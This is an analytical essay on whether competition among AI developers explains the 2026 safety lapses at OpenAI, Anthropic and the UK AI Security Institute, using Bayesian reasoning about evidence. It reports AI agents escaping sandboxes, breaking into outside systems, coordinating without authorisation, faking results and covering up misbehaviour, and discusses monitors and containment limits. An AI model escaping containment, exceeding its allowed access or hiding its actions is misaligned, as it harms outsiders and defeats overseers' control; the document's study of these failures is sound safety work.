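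The main threat to such a test is that the organisation under investigation usually controls the records. Employees may also avoid writing down an embarrassing reason, or may not know why their manager set a deadline. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to training data and the models involved. That would help explain a model's behaviour, but to explain what managers did, the experts would also need to see the managers' messages and speak to their staff in confidence.

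### How far one piece of evidence should move us

Bayes' theorem provides a way to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change our confidence. Fairfield and Charman recommend comparing two named explanations. For the race explanation and a rival such as misconfiguration, the rule is:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | race) / P(evidence | rival explanation)

The last part is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence would be under each explanation. Suppose we think competition and an ordinary mistake are equally likely explanations for a lapse, so the odds are 1 to 1. We then find a written request for a team to finish early because a competitor is about to release a model. If we would expect such a request in 30 per cent of cases where competition caused the lapse and 10 per cent of cases where an ordinary mistake did, the ratio is 3. The odds become 3 to 1,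 and our confidence that competition caused the lapse rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

Someone who began at 20 per cent would reach only about 43 per cent with the same message. The two would still disagree, but they could see that they disagreed about the starting point, not the message.

The strength of the evidence also depends on which alternative explanation we consider. If the message contains only "we need this by Friday", it may be three times as likely if a competitor caused the haste as if the lapse was an ordinary mistake. But a deadline set for investors would produce the same message, so for that comparison the ratio is about 1 and our confidence should not change.

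Now suppose the company publishes a report on the lapse that never mentions competitors. If competition caused the lapse, the company might still leave competition out 90 per cent of the time, because admitting it would be embarrassing and could expose the company to lawsuits. If competition did not cause the lapse, the company would leave it out perhaps 99 per cent of the time. The ratio is 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.91, so our confidence that competition was the cause falls only from 50 to 48 per cent.

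Silence about competitive motives is much stronger evidence if it comes from independent investigators with full access. If they would miss or omit such a motive only 20 per cent of the time, their silence would lower our confidence that competition explains the lapse from 50 to about 17 per cent. Collier teaches process tracing with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a guard dog stays quiet on the night a racehorse disappears. Holmes infers that the dog knew the visitor, because it would have barked at a stranger. A company's silence is weaker evidence because its report on its own lapse would rarely mention a competitive motive even if there was one.

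If investigators don't mention competitive pressure, that is also weak evidence against it unless they looked for it. In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues investigated the agents' behaviour, not the company's decisions.

Two independent messages, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise our confidence from 50 to 90 per cent. But if both managers were repeating the same speech by their chief executive, the second message would add little. Fairfield and Charman recommend judging each new item in light of the evidence already included. They also admit that putting numbers on this kind of evidence is rather arbitrary. The calculation is most useful for showing which assumption a conclusion depends on.

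### Missing reports and small numbers

Companies choose much of what the public learns about their lapses. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, many of them not yet public. The Decoder reported that METR had documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results. The two figures may cover different kinds of incident, but the public cases are clearly a small part of the whole.

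Documented incidents are probably also unrepresentative of lapses as a whole. Of the incidents in *Evaluation Blindness*, 83 per cent were of high or critical severity. The paper attributes this partly to reporting bias, because minor incidents are less likely to appear in court documents or regulatory filings, and partly to its selection of cases with documented harm. If competition mostly causes small lapses that do no harm, a collection like this could miss nearly all of them.

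Selective disclosure can even make competing labs appear to have fewer lapses than bodies outside the race when they actually have more, if the labs publish a much smaller share of their lapses. Collecting more published cases would not fix this, because they would have the same bias. Competition may also influence disclosure directly. A company might hide a lapse just before a release, then admit it after a rival has admitted something worse. In a timing study based on public reports, these changes in openness would look like changes in how careful the company was.

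The number of incidents also depends on how many tests a lab runs. Mills reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5 per cent of runs in an experiment where it could not complete its task any other way. At that rate, a lab would expect 15 attempts in 1,000 runs and 1,500 in 100,000, even with identical precautions. Researchers therefore need to compare incident rates, using the same definition of an incident for every operator.

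Laws that require incident reporting may help a little. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days of discovering them, but the individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The annual summaries, which begin in 2027, will contain only anonymised, combined figures, so outsiders can't use them to compare companies. Outsiders could learn more by drawing a random sample of tests from each company's logs, including tests where nothing went wrong, and checking which precautions staff took.

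Even complete records of the worst failures would leave researchers with few independent cases because, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, several labs' incidents involved the same contractor. Suppose researchers find nine apparently independent failures, and half of all days fall within a month of a rival's release. If six of the nine failures occurred on those days, the failure rate would be twice as high as on other days, but chance alone would put at least six there about 25 per cent of the time. If four of the nine came from one contractor's faulty environment, those four count as one case, which leaves only six independent cases and even weaker evidence of a pattern.

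### When pressure was "in the background"

A frontier lab nearly always faces competitive pressure, even when it takes every precaution. People often mention this pressure after a lapse, but we would expect to find it whether or not it caused the lapse. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and if we were 50 per cent confident that competition was the cause, we would stay at 50 per cent.

No observation can refute a general claim that competitive pressure explains safety lapses. Its supporters can say that a lab that skipped a test was under strong pressure, and that one that paused training for a month resisted the pressure. To make the claim testable, they have to name the precaution, the people who decided against it, and what less competition would have meant, such as an agreement that slowed every lab. They also have to say how much less likely the lapse would then have been.

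The background claim could still be true. Vaughan's account of Challenger suggests that years of pressure can shape an organisation's habits until nobody notices the pressure. A timing study would probably miss this. If a lab had long ago come to see 20 days of testing as normal because of competition, its tests would last 20 days both before and after a competitor's release. Finding no change would therefore count against a sudden reaction to rivals, but not against a slow loss of caution.

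If competition weakens precautions slowly, researchers could examine whether a company's precautions weakened over several years as it gained close rivals, while similar precautions held steady at organisations without close rivals. They would have to account for better models and more automated testing over the same years. Supporters of the claim should say in advance how long the effect should take and which organisations should not show it. Otherwise, they could explain away any negative result by saying that the effect needs more time or that an organisation in the comparison group had a rival after all.

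## What the records of the 2026 incidents support

The published records of the 2026 incidents describe what AI systems did in much more detail than what people decided. They still provide evidence for or against some explanations of five decisions. OpenAI let a test run continue on 27 June and resumed testing on 7 July. Anthropic relied on one layer of defence in tests run by a contractor, and produced training environments faster than it could vet them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents open internet access.

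### Letting the run continue on 27 June

According to OpenAI's technical report, on-call staff advised that stopping the ExploitGym run "was not required". The phrase suggests that they looked for a requirement to stop and found none. OpenAI is now deciding which behaviours staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. Agents had done both by 27 June, so such a rule would probably have required staff to escalate.

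Poor handling of alerts is the explanation that best fits this decision. Technical surprise fits poorly because another team had seen agents on the internet a month earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

The case that competition explains the lapse rests mostly on timing. METR's publication list, *Updates*, dates the group's summary of pre-release tests of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26 June, one day before the alert, so OpenAI may have been busy with a launch. But a company that launches something every six weeks is within three days of a launch about 17 per cent of the time (7 days out of 42), so this could easily be a coincidence. Stopping one run would have done little to help OpenAI's rivals, since the company never planned to sell the main model involved. Competition could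 still have contributed indirectly, by leaving too few people on call or by making it normal for staff to continue a run when in doubt.

### Resuming on 7 July

OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests two days after finding that agents had taken over its package store. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed. If anyone at OpenAI noticed these failed attempts, the repairs must have seemed to be working. The agents later got out through a different flaw that nobody had known about.

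Technical surprise therefore explains how the agents escaped, but not why OpenAI restarted so soon with so many agents. The leaders of the response probably thought they had fixed a software problem, and people who believe a problem is solved have no reason to wait, whether or not they have competitors.

Haste is more plausible here than on 27 June, because somebody had to choose when to restart and how large the first experiments would be. But OpenAI was much more cautious after 20 July, when it learned of its role in the break-in. It kept ExploitGym off and did not let even lower-risk cybersecurity tests resume automatically. Mills reports that the breach also led the company to slow the release of a model. OpenAI had the same rivals in late July as on 7 July, so the biggest change was probably how dangerous its leaders thought the agents were. Senators and reporters were also watching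 OpenAI by then, so another mistake would have done it more harm.

OpenAI has two bodies that might have objected to the restart. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, assesses whether safeguards are adequate, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. OpenAI writes that its safety governance processes covered the investigation and repairs after the incident, but does not mention consulting either body before 7 July.

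### One layer of defence at Anthropic

In the spring, Anthropic set its own computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. The tests run by its contractor, Irregular, lacked this protection. Anthropic's security team had started the effort because Mythos was worth stealing, employees were using many more agents, and new infrastructure was appearing quickly. None of these reasons involved protecting outsiders whose computers a test might reach.

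Weak liability could explain this pattern. The misunderstanding with the contractor could explain part of it, but not all of it, because Anthropic's internal tests also had wrong settings and little live monitoring.

Competition is a poor explanation for the absence of precautions that required few resources, such as checking the connection or adding a clear instruction to the prompt. It better explains the lack of a live monitor, which takes engineers and computing power. Anthropic built and deployed such a monitor within about five weeks of starting to search its records in July. It could presumably have done so earlier if managers had considered it urgent, and competition may have affected their priorities. The first break-in happened in January, so the reassignment of 150 engineers in the spring did not create the gap in monitoring.

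### Training environments that Anthropic could not vet in time

Of the four company decisions, the one behind Anthropic's admission about its training environments best fits the race explanation. People had to judge each environment that the automated checks flagged. Human review is slow and expensive, so a developer in a race would be tempted to neglect it. The problem also built up over time, so a single slip or a badly handled alert can't explain it.

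The records do not establish why Anthropic produced environments so quickly. Anthropic describes coordinated pacing as a way to guard against "race-to-the-bottom dynamics" across the industry, but it does not attribute its own backlog to them. A company without rivals might also produce environments quickly because they improve its models.

Suppose a company makes 100 environments a week and can vet 80. After ten weeks, 200 have gone unvetted. If a tenth of these are faulty, close to the share that Anthropic flagged during its freeze in April, about 20 faulty environments may have entered training. The company could prevent this by making 20 fewer a week or by hiring enough reviewers to vet 20 more. Only the first option means slowing down, so a company racing its competitors with plenty of money should hire the reviewers. If Anthropic did not, its managers may have noticed the backlog too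 late, or suitable reviewers may have been hard to find.

The freeze weakens the case that competitive pressure explains the safety lapses, but Anthropic began it only after the backlog had grown, so competition may have delayed it.

Anthropic's experiment with a model trained to cheat supports the link between poor vetting and dangerous behaviour, but provides no evidence about why the vetting fell behind.

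### A failure at an institute with nothing to sell

AISI says open internet access is common practice in testing advanced AI. Its staff did not tell the agents to stay off outside systems or avoid manipulating people, because earlier models had not clearly needed such instructions.

AISI already knew how to build detailed network controls, because it had them in all its evaluations except the simulated networks for cybersecurity tests. The best explanation for the open connection in those networks is the gradual acceptance of risk that Vaughan described at NASA. Neither a mistaken setting nor a wish to beat a competitor to market explains it.

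AISI's lapse is some evidence against the view that competition greatly increases such lapses, because AISI is outside the race. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that competition greatly increases them and that it makes no difference. A body outside the race might have a 30 per cent chance of a lapse like AISI's in the first case and a 60 per cent chance, the same as a company's, in the second. AISI's lapse would then lower our confidence that competition matters from 50 to 33 per cent. The evidence is weaker if several similar bodies have clean records, because AISI came to public attention through its failure.

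Defenders of the race explanation can reply that AISI tests at a pace the companies set. The institute writes that such incidents "reflect the speed at which AI is developing". If companies release stronger models every few months, a government tester may have little time to rethink its methods, and competition could be why they release models so quickly.

If we accept this reply, AISI's chance of a lapse might be 50 per cent even if competition greatly increases lapses, and our confidence would fall only to about 45 per cent. But AISI would also be much less useful as a comparison. If competition explains lapses both at companies and at bodies that do not compete, we need another way to find out what happens without competition.

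The reply also needs evidence of an actual deadline. In late July, AISI used seven models to compare an old simulated network with a new one. This was about a month after METR's summary of its pre-release tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the exercise does not look like a last-minute check before that model's launch. AISI may still have hurried to build the new network because its older tests had become too easy.

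AISI stopped faster than OpenAI after noticing a problem, and it also shut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. This doesn't necessarily show that an organisation without rivals finds it easier to stop, because the two had different information. AISI's staff had found malicious code on a public website within minutes, while OpenAI's staff had an alert about scanning inside their own network. OpenAI might also have stopped at once if it had known on 27 June that an agent was attacking outsiders.

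METR, another organization that does not sell models, reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public AI models earlier in the year. This is a weaker comparison because it was a theft by outsiders rather than a containment failure, but it shows that nonprofits also make security mistakes.

### Documents that would decide the five cases

Release schedules, staffing requests and messages about the cost of delay would be more informative than further details of how the agents behaved.

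| Decision | Most useful document | What would support the race explanation | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing on 27 June | Instructions to on-call staff and records of similar alerts | An earlier instruction to keep tests running because a rival was close | Staff gave the same advice when no results were due |
| Resuming on 7 July | The approval to restart and the release schedule as it stood on 5 July | Somebody proposed waiting and a manager refused because of a rival | Managers believed the repair was complete and saw no cost in waiting |
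| Anthropic's single layer | The agreement with Irregular and requests for monitoring staff | A manager refused monitoring to get a model out before a rival's | Each side thought the other had checked the connection |
| Unvetted training environments | Production targets and requests for reviewers before April | Managers raised the targets in response to a rival, despite the backlog | Managers did not know about the backlog, or tried to hire reviewers and failed |
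| AISI's internet access | The last risk assessment that approved it | A company's deadline left no time to reconsider the risk | Staff reused an old assessment although they had time to revise it |

Every organisation turns down some staffing requests, so a refusal is evidence of competitive pressure only if the money or people went to something that managers wanted to finish before a competitor did.

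### Who blames what

Alex Pascal of Harvard and some of the AI company employees who signed the July letter blame a race to the bottom. The records support this view most for the unvetted training environments and least for the cases where a two-minute check would have been enough.

Some politicians blamed OpenAI itself. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, called it "reckless" to continue testing after detecting rogue behaviour, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI faces US Senate probe into Hugging Face hack*. In a letter published by the Office of Representative Casar (2026), members of the House asked about possible negligence and complained that OpenAI had not released the relevant logs. Calling a decision reckless does not explain why a company made it, and a finding of negligence would be compatible with the race explanation, since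 hurrying can make a company negligent.

Many security specialists blame weak controls. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, reports that they advise treating agents like employees who might turn against the company, by limiting the agents' access and watching the network in real time. Kahn finds this more sensible than relying on what models write while they reason. The Next Web takes a similar view of Anthropic's four incidents, saying they were not caused by "a model deciding to break out". The specialists are right that ordinary precautions would have stopped several of the break-ins, but they don't explain why capable organisations had not taken them.

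Other researchers doubt that any box can reliably hold a system much smarter than the people who built it. Some evidence from 2026 supports this view, since OpenAI's models twice got out after the company had repaired or strengthened its defences. OpenAI now advises organisations not to assume any single control is fully robust. But the limits of containment do not explain why nobody checked an open connection, or why staff let a run continue after an alert.

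These views imply different outcomes without competition. If competition is the main cause, developers would take more care without it and have fewer failures. If faulty test environments are the main cause, wrong settings would remain about as common. If no form of containment can hold a smarter system, slower development would postpone the failures but not prevent them.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the groups of agents on OpenAI's message boards as AI "civilizations". Critics replied that this drew attention away from OpenAI's responsibility and its lax security. Kahn accepts their point about responsibility but thinks such metaphors help the public understand the danger. The critics have the better argument when it comes to explaining safety lapses, because the metaphor leaves out the people who restarted the test.

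### What 272 experts believed

Experts were worried about competition before any of these incidents. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), published in June, reports a Delphi study of 272 AI experts. In a Delphi study, experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, see each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. This one covered 24 risks in three rounds in late 2025, and each expert rated the severity only of risks in their own field.

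The experts gave "competitive dynamics" an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, the same as dangerous capabilities and as weapons and cyberattacks. They put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, between 2025 and 2030 at 16.6 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 12.0 to 21.6. Assuming companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions, they put the chance at 7 per cent.

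This fall of about ten percentage points was among the largest for any risk, so the experts may have thought the danger from competition was fairly easy to reduce. Saeri and colleagues caution that risks with higher initial ratings had more room to fall. When all the experts named their three greatest concerns, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices.

The study is good evidence of what informed people believed, and hindsight about the 2026 break-ins could not have influenced them. But it is not evidence that competition caused any particular lapse. The definition the experts received already stated that racing increases the risk that developers release unsafe systems, so they rated how bad this effect would be, not whether it exists. The definition also concerned releases, whereas most of the 2026 failures happened in private tests. Saeri and colleagues describe the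 figures as a summary of beliefs, not of real-world frequencies.

In their discussion, Saeri and colleagues also argue that a developer who slows down bears the losses while society as a whole benefits, and they note that experts mentioned race pressure in their written comments. This interpretation is reasonable and matches the racing models. But we would expect the same survey answers whether the advice of 27 June was due to competition or to a badly designed alert system, so the study should not change our view of that decision.

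### Investigations that could reach managers

A week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, METR called for independent investigations of serious AI incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would ask what "motives" drove an agent's behaviour and how training produced them. They would also ask which safeguards were active, whether the agent might have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

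To answer these questions, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the deepest investigations, a company would retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests using a narrower one to publish basic facts sooner.

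Investigators with all of this access might discover which training task taught an agent to cheat, yet learn nothing about why a manager restarted the test. Staff interviews would help explain the restart only if investigators were allowed to ask about deadlines, staffing and competitors.

The outside investigation at OpenAI shows that the terms of an investigation matter. In a letter citing The New York Times, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) objected that OpenAI dictated the terms and allowed data from only one week. On the forum LessWrong, commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* complained that the investigators could answer only seven agreed questions. One argued that the investigators also depended on OpenAI's goodwill for access to future incidents, and that a neutral body should have the same access as the National Transportation Safety Board, which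 investigates American plane crashes. Peter Wildeford similarly said that people would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way.

The NTSB can subpoena records, and it examines training and work schedules as well as broken parts. Federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, so companies have somewhat less reason to hide mistakes from it. An investigator of AI incidents would need similar powers to find organisational causes. It would have to set its own scope, so that a company could not exclude the weeks when its staff first saw a problem. It would need to obtain managers' messages, old versions of schedules and rejected staffing requests, and to interview employees without their bosses present. It would also need to be free to publish its conclusions without the company's approval, while keeping trade secrets and dangerous technical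 details private.

Investigators would have to secure the evidence quickly. Kahn notes that OpenAI had not preserved about 10 per cent of its agents' activity logs. Agents may also try to alter the evidence. In October METR argued that developers should protect their logging tools as carefully as their most important security systems, because AI systems are starting to cover up misbehaviour. A duty to preserve records should also cover employees' messages, since companies often delete these on a fixed schedule.

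An investigator should also check how OpenAI's staff handled similar alerts when no launch was near. If they let, say, 18 of 20 such alerts pass in June, including many in weeks without a launch, the advice of 27 June was probably routine. Haste would be a better explanation if they usually stopped suspicious runs but let this one continue just before a deadline.

Employees who expect punishment may say less in a compulsory investigation than they would to a friendly outsider. In a voluntary investigation, however, a company can refuse the questions it least wants to answer. Congressional committees could get around a refusal by subpoenaing documents. Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over documents. But a committee of politicians may be more interested in assigning blame than in comparing explanations.

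METR is investigating Anthropic's incidents, and AISI plans to have METR review AISI's failure too. If METR is allowed to ask both organisations about deadlines, staffing and who decided to accept the risk, it could compare a company that has competitors with a body that has none.
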